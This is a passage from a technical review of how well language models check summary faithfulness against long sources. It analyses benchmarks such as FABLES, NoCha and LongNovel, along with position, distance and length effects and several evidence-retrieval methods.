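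Across all 1,001 pairs, incomplete evidence had the same effect as the quotations in *FABLES*. With five excerpts, GPT-4o correctly rejected 90.0% of the false claims but approved only 33.7% of the true ones. With 50 excerpts, which made up 17% of a book on average, it rejected 79.6% of the false claims and approved 65.7% of the true ones. Missing evidence mainly caused it to reject true claims, because it was prompted to judge them from the excerpts alone, which often lacked the supporting evidence.

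### The same claims with less text

A model could score low on claims about whole books because the text is long or because the evidence is scattered. Karpinska and colleagues separated these two causes by using four collections of short pieces, mostly stories. Each claim concerned one story, and the model read either that story alone (8,500 tokens on average) or the entire collection (81,000 to 129,000 tokens). Only the amount of irrelevant text differed between the two conditions.

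All six models judged 25 of the pairs in both conditions:

| Model | Whole collection | Story alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 60% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 56% | 64% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 48% | 48% |
| Average | 47% | 62% |

Irrelevant text lowered the average by 15 points, but the effect varied widely and a single pair is worth 4 points for each model. Claude 3 Opus lost the most, dropping 40 points on these pairs and 26 on the full set of 69, though the study's text cites a drop of up to 44.5.

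Even when the models read only a single story of a few thousand words, which limited how far apart the evidence could be, they failed 38% of the pairs. Removing the irrelevant text therefore closed less than a third of the gap to a perfect score on these claims. The remaining failures must have other causes, such as inferences that the models did not make.

GPT-4o reached 72% on the same 25 pairs when given 50 retrieved excerpts, the same result as when given the story alone. Retrieval seems to work well when all the evidence is in one part of a long text, because it removes irrelevant material and doesn't have to connect distant passages.

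### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The models tested on NoCha had to explain each verdict before giving it. Three of the researchers checked 293 explanations of correct verdicts about seven books they had read, and found mistakes in 95, about a third. The share with mistakes ranged from 17% for Claude 3 Opus to 66% for Gemini Flash 1.5, with GPT-4o at 22%.

Some explanations identified the wrong detail as false. One false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* is that Sonya befriends Trey's cousin Owen Poole, who becomes involved in solving the mystery of the lost brides. Owen is Sonya's cousin, whom she did not know she had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the claim false, but its explanation treated Owen as Trey's cousin and wrongly stated that he did not try to solve the mystery.

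Other explanations included invented evidence. GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped dispose of a body in Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*, but the quotation it gave as support, in which one character grabs another by the neck, does not appear in the book.

Accuracy therefore overstates how often the models found and connected the right evidence. Scoring claims in pairs removes some lucky verdicts, but a model can still label both claims correctly for a bad reason. In the Owen Poole example, someone who used the checker's explanation to correct the summary would delete an accurate detail and leave the error in place.

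### Newer models

All these scores come from models released by mid-2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. The scores show which claims were difficult for those models, but they don't show how well current models can handle a book. The differences between kinds of evidence may hold for longer than the scores, although a model that reads long texts more reliably could change the differences too.

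Researchers have continued to use NoCha. *CLIPPER* (2025) trains models on automatically generated claims about books and tests whether the training carries over to NoCha, whose claims it describes as much harder than the claims it generates. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) uses NoCha to test a retrieval method. *LongNovel* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on summaries of novels.

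### How reliable the labels are

Every score in these studies treats a reader's verdict as correct. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on averaging bias suggests that people tend to approve a summary when most of it is right, give a reason to question that. Their argument starts from an annotator who follows the strict rule that every sentence must be faithful. Suppose that a summary has *M* sentences, that each is independently faithful with probability *p*, and that a judge labels every sentence correctly. The annotator's verdicts then have a correlation of 1 with the strict rule, and a lower one with the average of the sentence labels:

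correlation with the average = √[*M* × *p*ᴹ⁻¹ ÷ (1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ᴹ⁻¹)]

For three sentences that are each 90% likely to be faithful, this is 0.95. If the average matches human verdicts better than the strict rule does, the annotators are probably not following the rule. Errors by the judge could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm reverses the strict verdict but moves the average only slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the error rate this would require and checked 492 sentences by hand. All five language models they used as judges stayed below that rate, though not always by much. On one dataset the required rate was 32%, and the worst judge disagreed with the human check on 29% of sentences.

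*FABLES* and NoCha are less exposed to this bias because their readers judged one claim at a time, but a single claim can have several parts. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis within individual sentences from two other datasets, and human verdicts again followed the average of the parts more closely than the strict rule. One *FABLES* claim is that Juniper feels admiration, intimidation and self-doubt when she meets Athena. A reader who agreed with only two of the three might have accepted the whole claim. The option to mark a claim as partly supported should have caught many such cases, and the test of automatic checkers excluded claims marked that way.

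Even a few wrong labels could change the results of that test. Claude 3 Opus flagged about 31 claims that the readers had marked as faithful. If the readers had missed real errors in ten of them, correcting those labels would raise its F1 on unfaithful claims from 0.58 to 0.68 while changing only 1.5% of the faithful labels.

The direct checks of the *FABLES* labels are encouraging but small. For two of the books, a second reader judged 115 claims and agreed with the first on 91.3%. Because both readers marked most claims as faithful, they would have agreed on about 77% by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The roughly ten disagreements matter because unfaithful claims are so rare. Individual readers were consistent. In five books, the researchers found 46 claims with the same meaning in the first and last summaries a reader judged, and each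 claim received the same label both times.

*VeriTrail* (2025) extended the dataset with summaries of 22 of the books, using two of the original models and the same settings. It labelled 12% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims as not fully supported, while the readers in *FABLES* had given 28% of that model's claims a label other than faithful. The books and claims are not identical, but such a large difference suggests that error rates also depend on how a study splits and labels claims.

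NoCha's labels are more secure. Whoever wrote a false claim put the error there deliberately, so the label doesn't depend on someone noticing it, and two of the researchers reviewed every pair. The second readers disagreed with the original labels in only two of the 76 pairs they judged. In one, the second reader misremembered the length of an engagement, which the book mentions only once. In the other, the claims' writer had confused *The Great Gatsby* with a film version. Errors this rare could explain only a few points of the gap between the readers and the 2024 models.

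## How position, distance and length affect a checker

A checker that reads the whole annual report, including both page 3 and the correction on page 88, can still approve the claim that revenue rose 30%. The cause might be where the evidence is, how far apart its parts are, or how much other text surrounds it.

| Variable | A change to the annual report that would test it | What has to stay the same |
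|---|---|---|
| Position | Put pages 3 and 88 side by side and move the pair to the start, middle or end | The distance between the pages and the total length |
| Distance | Move the two pages apart | The total length and, as far as possible, the position |
| Length | Add pages about other subjects | The position and distance of the two pages |

Position, distance and length are hard to separate. Two passages can't be further apart than the source is long, so large distances occur only in long sources. When the passages are as far apart as possible, one is near the start and the other near the end, where many models find information most easily. Adding text to a source usually changes all three.

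### Evidence in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage per question contained the answer. The others came from a search for related text, so they looked relevant. The researchers varied the position of the passage containing the answer and measured how often the models answered correctly.

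Accuracy was usually highest when the useful passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%. It answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the useful passage, and 56.1% from memory, with no passages. When it received 20 or 30 passages with the useful one in the worst position, it scored lower than it did from memory. A version of the model with a context window four times as large had almost the same curve.

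A second task replaced ordinary language with 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers. The models were given one identifier and had to return the one paired with it. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy in its worst case with 300 pairs. So some models could already find an exact match anywhere in their input in 2023.

Each task depends on a single piece of evidence, so it isolates the effect of position but doesn't test whether a model can combine two passages.

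The U shape has not held up as a general rule. *HELMET* (2024) extended the experiment to inputs of 128,000 tokens and placed the answer at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start.

### Why position matters

Most language models process text in one direction, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Liu and colleagues compared such models with encoder-decoder models, which read the input in both directions. On inputs no longer than those in its training, the performance of one encoder-decoder model, Flan-UL2, varied by only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions of the relevant information. On longer inputs, it too did worse when that information was in the middle.

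A one-directional model also reads the passages before a question placed at the end, so the question can't affect how it processes them. When Liu and colleagues put the query both before and after the data, every model became nearly perfect at matching identifiers. The same change hardly affected the curve for the Wikipedia questions, so the question's placement can't fully explain that curve.

A checker can also be given the summary before or after the source. *LongNovel* tested both orders on fiction of up to 100,000 tokens. At that length, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67% with the summary last and 48% with it first. GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the summary last and 71% with it first. The small model Qwen3-8B did better with the summary first, at 59% against 48%. The best order therefore depends on the model, and for some checkers the order has a larger effect than any that researchers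 have measured for the position of the evidence.

Liu and colleagues found a curve with the same shape in a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Such training was another possible cause of the curve, since instructions usually come at the start of the training examples, but it reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to around 4.

Later work offers two further explanations. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives U-shaped influence from the architecture itself, specifically from the one-directional reading described above and from residual connections, which carry each token's representation from one layer of the model to the next. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) instead attributes the problem to training that gives models too little reason to look for crucial facts in the middle. In that study,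 a 7-billion-parameter model lost much less information from the middle after training on questions that required one or more segments of roughly 128 tokens, hidden in inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The two accounts are compatible, because an architecture can favour certain positions and training can then strengthen or weaken that tendency. This would also explain why models with similar architectures have different curves. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the input, while the two larger ones had the U-shaped curve.

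### Reordering a checker's input

Wan and colleagues tested position directly on a checker, using five of the collections in their comparison of whole-source reading with the highest-score rule. For each summary, they found the source document or section most similar to it and moved that text to the start, middle or end. GPT-4o then judged the summary against the whole source. These are its balanced accuracies, in percent:

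| Collection | Original order | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| Chemistry articles | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| Medical articles | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| News (MultiNews) | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Differing news reports (DiverseSumm) | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Average | 62.1 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 63.1 |

The middle has the lowest average, but only by about 1.5 points, and the start was the worst position for the medical articles and for DiverseSumm. Much of the difference in averages comes from the chemistry articles. Without them, the averages are 63.7% for the start, 62.8% for the middle and 63.9% for the end.

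The original order shows roughly how much accuracy can vary for reasons other than position. In both news collections the documents were already in random order, so accuracy on the original order should fall within the range of the other three figures. But it was 4.5 points below the lowest in one collection and almost a point above the highest in the other. These differences are about as large as the supposed effect of position.

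Wan and colleagues' figures support the conclusion that the order of documents can change GPT-4o's verdicts as a checker. This is a fault, because reordering independent news articles doesn't change which claims they support. Wan and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o shows "lost-in-the-middle" behaviour, but their figures don't support this stronger claim, and they acknowledge that there is no clear trend across the collections.

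The test also measures the effect of position imprecisely. A summary of seven sentences may draw on several documents, so moving the most similar one leaves the evidence for some sentences elsewhere. Moving a document can also change the distance between relevant passages. Labeling all the evidence for each claim and moving only that evidence would be more precise.

### Position bias in writing

Many studies of how position affects summaries examine the model that writes the summary. If that model ignores the middle of a source, its summary will leave things out, but omissions don't make a summary unfaithful. A checker that ignores the middle will misjudge any claim whose evidence is there.

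The two biases can also hide each other. If summaries rarely use the middle of their sources, few of their claims will need evidence from there, so tests on those summaries will seldom reveal that a checker reads the middle badly.

Wan and colleagues measured how faithful summaries were when the most important document came at the start, middle or end. The average scores over five collections were 76.7, 76.1 and 79.3, respectively. The end scored highest only because of one collection, in which the score rose from 66.4 at the start to 85.5 at the end. Over the other four, the averages were 79.2, 77.9 and 77.7. MiniCheck produced these scores, so its errors could account for differences this small.

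Other researchers have studied which parts of the source a summary uses, often by counting the word sequences the two share. This method works badly when the summary paraphrases. Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, used a model that takes a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how close they are in meaning. On a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, human annotators had also chosen 78% of the source sentences the model selected, compared with 50% of those selected by matching word pairs.

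With this method, the U shape did not appear in short documents. The models' summaries drew less on the beginning than human summaries did, and more on the middle and later sections. On a scale from 0 (the start of a news article) to 1 (its end), the content of human summaries had an average position of 0.32, while the averages for five language models ranged from 0.36 to 0.42. The researchers also joined pairs of documents in both orders. The order often changed how many sentences a model used from each document, but in 27 of 30 comparisons it did not detectably change which parts of the document those sentences came from.

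Rahimi and colleagues argue that their results on collections of news articles refute the "lost-in-the-middle" effect. They note that the median position of the content was close to 0.5 for most models, but a summary that drew equally on the start and end and ignored the middle could have the same median. Their comparison of the full distributions is better evidence, and it shows that four of the five models used nearly the same positions as human writers. The exception was Mistral. When summarizing scientific papers, it took 38% of its content from the first section, compared with 27% for human summaries.

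This study used small or old models and measured their use of content, not its accuracy. *Lost-In-The-Later* reports a different pattern in open-ended answers, where models tend to overlook information later in the input. The direction of position bias when models write therefore seems to depend on the task, the kind of document and how researchers trace the content. None of these results predicts where a checker will miss evidence.

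### Contradictions up to 101,000 words apart

The best test of distance comes from research on writing novels with language models. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to look for contradictions in generated stories. (This is a different Wan from the author of the reordering test.) To test whether the model would miss contradictions whose two halves were far apart, they planted some.

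Each planted contradiction consisted of two explicit statements that could not both be true. The later statement was always in the final chapters, in a stretch of roughly 10,000 words. The earlier one was either just before that stretch, halfway through the text preceding it, or in the opening chapter. The stories were about 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words long, and the two statements were up to about 101,000 words apart.

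DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all 120 contradictions and put 119 of them in the right category. The one it miscategorized was in a 10,000-word story. Neither story length nor the distance between the statements predicted detection.

This is strong evidence that distance alone need not make a checker fail. The task resembled noticing that page 88 of the annual report corrects the 2024 revenue figure printed on page 41. It was harder in one respect, because the model had to search without a specific claim to check.

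The contradictions were easy in other ways. The statements were conspicuous and made sense on their own, so the model did not have to work out who "she" was or infer an unstated fact. Each pair also shared a unique marker, which the researchers added so that a program could recognise when the model had detected the contradiction. The marker may also have helped the model connect the statements. At the widest separation, one statement was near the start of the story and the other near the end, positions that many models handle well. But the model also found every contradiction whose first statement was in the middle of the preceding text.

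A checker that finds 30 out of 30 contradictions at 100,000 words could still have a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

False alarms were common. Wan and Chen also planted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, and the model reported six of them as contradictions of the type being tested. A checker that reports contradictions too readily will also find more of the real ones, so some of the model's success may have come from over-reporting.

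### Facts scattered through a long input

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels and asked four models to repeat the facts or draw inferences from them. In one part of the experiment, they put the facts in a single paragraph and moved it through the text. In another, they filled each model's context window and scattered ten facts in nine different patterns.

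The researchers use the term "distributional collapse" for a failure caused by dispersed facts. Their clearest example is GPT-5-mini, but its results point to position instead:

| Where the ten facts stood | Facts repeated correctly | Inferences correct |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 100% | 90% |
| Mostly near the two ends | 100% | 100% |
| Bell curve around the middle | 60% | 60% |
| Tight cluster in the middle | 0% | 0% |

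The model did well when the facts were far apart and failed completely when they were close together in the middle. Each row comes from one response to a 30-question quiz. If that response goes wrong, all its answers can fail together, so zero out of ten is weaker evidence than ten separate failures.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili argue that position can't explain everything, because Claude Haiku 4.5 drew only 20% of the inferences correctly even with the facts near the two ends. But that model did poorly in every arrangement. With its context window full, it drew only 48% correctly even when all the facts were in one paragraph.

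A better way to look for an effect of scattering is to average over the positions of the single paragraph and over the nine scattered patterns. Both sets of results below come from full context windows:

| Model | Repeated, one paragraph | Repeated, scattered | Inferred, one paragraph | Inferred, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 81% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 72% | 88% | 74% |
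| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 48% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 98% | 92% | 79% |

All four models did worse with scattered facts, assuming that the questions in both parts were equally hard. But a model needs only one sentence to repeat a fact, so the losses in the "repeated" columns can't come from combining distant evidence. An isolated sentence with an invented fact is probably harder to find in a Balzac novel than a whole paragraph of invented facts. Goldman and colleagues call this difficulty of finding information "dispersion".

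If combining facts across a distance were an additional problem, scattering should hurt inferences more than it hurts repetition. That happened only with DeepSeek-V3.2, which lost 13 points on inferences and 1 on repetition. The other three models lost slightly more on repetition. These results fit those of Wan and Chen if the hard part is noticing an inconspicuous sentence and distance matters little once a model has noticed both facts.

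When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told the models not to make anything up and to report when a fact was missing, GPT-5-mini became too cautious. With its context window full and the facts in one paragraph, it repeated 72% of them instead of 89%. This matters for checkers because they are usually told to rely on the source alone. A checker that became too cautious in the same way would reject faithful claims as unsupported even though the evidence was in its input.

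### Length with the evidence in plain view

Extra text can reduce a model's accuracy even when it doesn't make the evidence harder to find. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on problems in mathematics, question answering and coding, and lengthened the input while keeping it within the models' advertised limits. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85%.

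Performance fell by a similar amount when all the evidence came immediately before the question. The evidence was then in one place near the end of the input, so neither distance nor an unfavourable position can have caused the drop. The researchers also report that the drop did not depend on distracting material.

Asking the models to recite the evidence before solving the problem reduced the loss. Since reciting puts the relevant facts into a short passage next to the answer, this improvement suggests that the models had found the evidence but used it less well in a long input.

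The range from 13.9% to 85% is too wide to predict what would happen to a particular checker, and none of the tasks was to check a summary. But the result agrees with the short-story comparison in NoCha, where adding unrelated stories lowered the models' average by 15 points.

### LongNovel: the same task at four lengths

*LongNovel* measures how checkers perform as the source grows. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English fiction, half of them unfaithful. The passages are about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long, and the checker scores each summary as a whole. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent:

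| Checker | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5 | 73.5 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 77.5 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
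| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

The researchers describe a downward trend, and accuracy did fall for several models, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose by 4.5 points. Scores can fall below 50% because the researchers counted missing or unusable verdicts as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero at the two longest settings because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it was given.

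Each of the two longest settings has only 100 summaries. For GPT-5.2 at 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 82%, which includes its score at 16,000 tokens, so its decline between those lengths could be due to chance.

The errors changed in different ways as the source grew:

| Checker | Faithful approved, 16,000 | Faithful approved, 100,000 | Unfaithful caught, 16,000 | Unfaithful caught, 100,000 |
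|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84% | 84% | 73% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 70% | 77% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 66% | 75% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 98% | 58% | 36% |

DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient and missed nearly two-thirds of the unfaithful summaries at the longest setting. GPT-5.2 caught as many as before but raised more false alarms.

The length of the source may not be the reason for those false alarms, because the summaries also became longer. The researchers set target lengths of 900 words for the shortest sources and 1,500 for the longest, and a longer summary gives a checker more chances to object to something. If false alarms are equally likely in every part of a summary, then:

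share approved at 1,500 words = (share approved at 900 words)^(1,500 ÷ 900)

For GPT-5.2 this predicts 0.80^1.67, or 69%, and the observed figure is 70%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it predicts 63%, and the observed figure is 66%. The longer summaries could therefore account for all the additional false alarms, but they don't explain why DeepSeek-V3 caught fewer errors.

The effect of the checking method also varied by model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 67% to 75% at 100,000 tokens, lowered DeepSeek-V3 from 67% to 61%, and made almost no difference to GPT-5.2.

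A retrieval method divided each summary into pieces of about 75 characters, compared each piece with a window of the source and rejected the summary if any piece failed. The model checked failed pieces against the full source before finalizing a rejection. GPT-5.2 gained one or two points with this method. DeepSeek-V3 fell to 50% at the longest setting because it approved only 8% of the faithful summaries. Because a single failed piece is enough to reject a summary, even a small error rate per piece can reject many faithful summaries. If the checker wrongly rejects each piece 5% of the time, a faithful summary with 20 pieces has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of passing.

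### Whether LongNovel's errors span several chapters

The evidence about one error can be in a single paragraph even when the source is many chapters long. The *LongNovel* paper claims that finding its errors requires checking across chapters, but its reason, that each source consists of consecutive chapters, doesn't establish this.

The researchers planted errors in a way that makes local evidence likely. Annotators wrote a summary for each chapter or section of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and language models then altered details in human-written summaries. A changed name or number usually contradicts the chapter the detail came from. Other unfaithful summaries contain errors that models made naturally, and the paper does not report how much text is needed to find those.

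One of its examples does need distant evidence. A summary states that a character named Su Qin knelt at his master's grave for three thousand years. In the source, an unnamed first-person narrator does this, and Su Qin first appears in a later chapter. To find the error, a checker has to keep track of who the narrator is.

Most of the other examples look local, and a checker can settle each of the following three from one scene or sentence. One summary of *Sense and Sensibility* misnames Edward Ferrars as Robert. Another states that an examination hall held more than 26,000 candidates, where the source has "more than twenty thousand six hundred". A third, of *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*, has Tess waking the sleepwalking Angel Clare, although in the novel she takes care not to.

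The results by type of error suggest that relations between events are harder to check than numbers. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. To check the order of two events, a reader needs to find both, and they may be in different chapters. But they may also be in the same scene, so these figures don't separate the effect of distance from the difficulty of reasoning about time.

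*LongNovel* is therefore mainly a test of length. Its labels may also become less reliable as the sources grow. Language models supplied many of the labels, and two annotators checked 204 of the 600 test summaries. If the labelling models missed more errors in long sources, a checker that noticed those errors would score lower for catching them.

### Models from 2026

When the evidence is explicit, length and distance no longer affect at least some 2026 models. Wan and Chen first tried a weaker model on their planted contradictions, and its detection rate fell from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate did not decline. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ similarly in *LongNovel*.

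Position effects depend on the model too. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili moved a single paragraph of facts through the text, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 repeated the facts almost perfectly from any depth. GPT-5-mini dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was halfway through, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did markedly worse in the middle than at either end. All four are smaller or cheaper models from 2025. No comparable test covers the strongest models of late 2026, so users who need to know whether one of them is weaker at some positions would have to test it.

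One effect of length persisted even in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which reported fewer contradictions per word in longer stories. When Wan and Chen asked it to list every contradiction in a complete story, it reported an average of 3.7 for stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 for 50,000 and 9.3 for 100,000. They think the model could not list them all, though longer stories might contain fewer errors per page. They later asked only for contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, but let the model use the rest of the story as evidence. The rate of reported errors then no longer fell steadily with length, although an improved system had written those stories.

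A model that can find any one contradiction may therefore miss some when it has to find them all in one pass. Similarly, a checker that has to judge a 1,500-word summary all at once could miss errors, even if it would have judged each sentence correctly when asked about it separately.

Other failures occur in fairly short sources. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 27% of the unfaithful summaries at 16,000 tokens, more than at any greater length. In one 16,000-token example, an emperor puts down a rebellion with 40,000 troops, and a different army of 70,000 has already left for another war. The summary gives the emperor 70,000 troops. A DeepSeek-V4 model gave it full marks, although the source repeatedly states the correct figure in its account of the campaign.

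## Methods for checking claims with non-local evidence

To judge "Revenue rose 30%", a checker has to find the figure on page 3 and the correction on page 88, and then combine them. Position and length can interfere with both steps. Most methods help with only part of the task:

| Method | Finding the passages | Combining them | Position and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing an evidence set | Ranks the source's sentences | Judges the selected ones together | Keeps the input short |
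| Splitting the claim | Makes each search more precise | Leaves comparisons still to check | No direct effect |
| Questions and answers | Left to the model | Left to the model | No direct effect |
| Repeated search | Follows links between passages | Left to the model | Keeps the input short |
| Training on built claims | Helps if the training texts are long | Helps within short texts | Not tested separately |
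| Pointers in the summary | Relies on the summariser | Left to the checker | Keeps the input short |
| Checking level by level | Relies on earlier summaries | Works in small steps | Keeps each input short |

### Growing an evidence set

Joining several retrieved passages before judging them avoids the main fault of the highest-score rule, which scores each passage alone. But some claims need one passage and others need several, so a fixed number will often be wrong. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, present a checker called InFusE that chooses the number separately for each summary sentence. (This is a different Zhang from the author of *Averaging Bias*.)

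The researchers first used word overlap to estimate how many source sentences each summary sentence draws on. In four collections, 18% to 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one. The source sentences were spread over 15 sentences or more in 64% of these cases for government reports and 71% for chemistry articles, so roughly a ninth to a third of all summary sentences in those two collections drew on widely separated text. This estimate is only a rough guide to non-local evidence, because two source sentences can share words with a summary sentence even if either one would support it alone.

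InFusE uses a small entailment model and works in five steps:

1. Score each source sentence by how strongly it entails the summary sentence and how strongly the summary sentence entails it, and add the two scores. The second score helps to find source sentences that support only part of the claim.
2. Rank the source sentences by this total.
3. Put the top sentence in the evidence set and compute the probabilities that the set supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral.
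4. Add the next sentence and recompute, for as long as the probability of "neutral" keeps falling.
5. When it stops falling, remove the last sentence added and use the support score of the remaining set.

The next table compares InFusE with other ways of using the same entailment model. Each figure is the percent chance that a faithful summary scores higher than an unfaithful one, so random guessing would give 50. The first group contains meetings, chemistry articles, scientific preprints, government reports and sets of news articles.

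| Evidence for each summary sentence | Five longer or more varied collections | Two collections of single news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source, in chunks with averaged scores | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Best single sentence (SummaC) | 60.3 | 72.4 |
| Five sentences, joined | 57.7 | 74.7 |
| Growing set (InFusE) | 62.3 | 74.8 |
| Growing set, with summary sentences split | 63.2 | 73.3 |

In the first group, joining a fixed number of sentences was worse than keeping the best one. The growing set beat both, but its lead over the best single sentence was only 1.9 points, a small gain for a method designed for claims that need several sentences. Either few of these claims needed widely separated evidence, or the entailment model could not make much use of it because its training examples were mostly a sentence or two long.

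The stopping rule can also end the search too early. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of "neutral" can rise briefly and then fall, and they think some of the more heavily paraphrased news summaries needed more sentences than InFusE collected. An early stop can also miss a correction. Suppose the lines from pages 3 and 41 rank highest for "Revenue rose 30%". Together they support the claim, so the probability of "neutral" drops almost to zero, and nearly any further sentence will raise it. InFusE would then stop before reaching the correction on page 88 and approve the claim.

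### Splitting the claim

Splitting a summary sentence can make the search for its evidence more precise. In one of the study's examples, a sentence about the airline Lufthansa combines a legal challenge to a pilots' strike with the possible cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The whole sentence scores low against every sentence in the article. After splitting, the part about the legal challenge scores 7.81 against a sentence about the airline's court appeal, compared with 0.37 for the whole sentence. The part about cancellations scores no higher than 1.74 against any sentence, and the article never gives that number of flights.

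The effect of splitting varied with the kind of summary. It raised InFusE's score from 54.1 to 59.3 on chemistry articles and from 71.4 to 73.9 on preprints, where summary sentences tend to be dense. It lowered the score from 53.2 to 49.4 on sets of news articles, whose summaries copy more of their wording from the source. Splitting had little effect on verdicts in *MiniCheck*, but *MiniCheck* suggests that a checker may still need it to retrieve evidence. Each part must also make sense on its own if a program is to search for evidence about it. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, GPT-4 replaced pronouns and filled in missing context, changing 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. This did not improve any checker's average accuracy, but those datasets already supplied the relevant documents.

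Splitting does not remove the need to combine evidence. Suppose a summary of the annual report contains the faithful sentence "Revenue fell 5%, from 40 million in 2023 to 38 million in 2024." It has three parts:

| Part | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Revenue was 40 million in 2023 | Page 3 |
| Revenue was 38 million in 2024 | Page 88, and page 41 if the note does not name the figure it corrects |
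| Revenue fell 5% | The evidence for both figures |

The third part is as hard to check against separate pages as the original sentence. If the checker drops it, the other two parts will pass, but so would a sentence that gave the same figures but claimed a fall of 15%.

A better procedure is to confirm the two figures first and then check the comparison against them:

change = (38 − 40) ÷ 40 = −5%

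The comparison now depends on two short statements instead of 86 pages of text, but its result is reliable only if the figures have been checked correctly. "Revenue was 52 million in 2024" would also pass under the highest-score rule, because page 41 contains that number, and the same calculation would then confirm a rise of 30%. The shorter claim "Revenue rose 30%" contains no revenue amounts to check separately, so the checker must first work out which ones it needs.

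### Questions and answers

A checker can find those figures by turning the claim into questions. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, use this approach for whole summaries. A language model writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary, along with the summary's answers. It then answers the same questions from the source, without seeing the first set of answers. A program compares each pair of answers and gives it a similarity *s* between 0 and 1. For *n* questions, the consistency score is:

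score = (1 ÷ *n*) × (sum of all values of *s* above 0.6)

When two answers differ, the user sees the question, the summary's answer and the source's answer, which makes the error easy to correct.

Comparing the answers can introduce errors. One of the similarity measures counts shared words. If the summary's answer is "revenue rose 30%" and the source's is "revenue rose 3%", two of the three words match, so *s* is 0.67 and the pair counts as consistent.

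The method also leaves the hard part, finding all the relevant evidence, to the model that reads the source. If that model is asked how revenue changed and finds page 41 but misses page 88, it will answer that revenue rose 30%, which matches the summary.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The better of their two models reached 0.68 on news articles and 0.49 on scientific papers. On government reports it reached only 0.03 to 0.27, depending on the similarity measure, and none of those results was statistically significant. The papers and reports were about equally long, so source length does not explain the difference.

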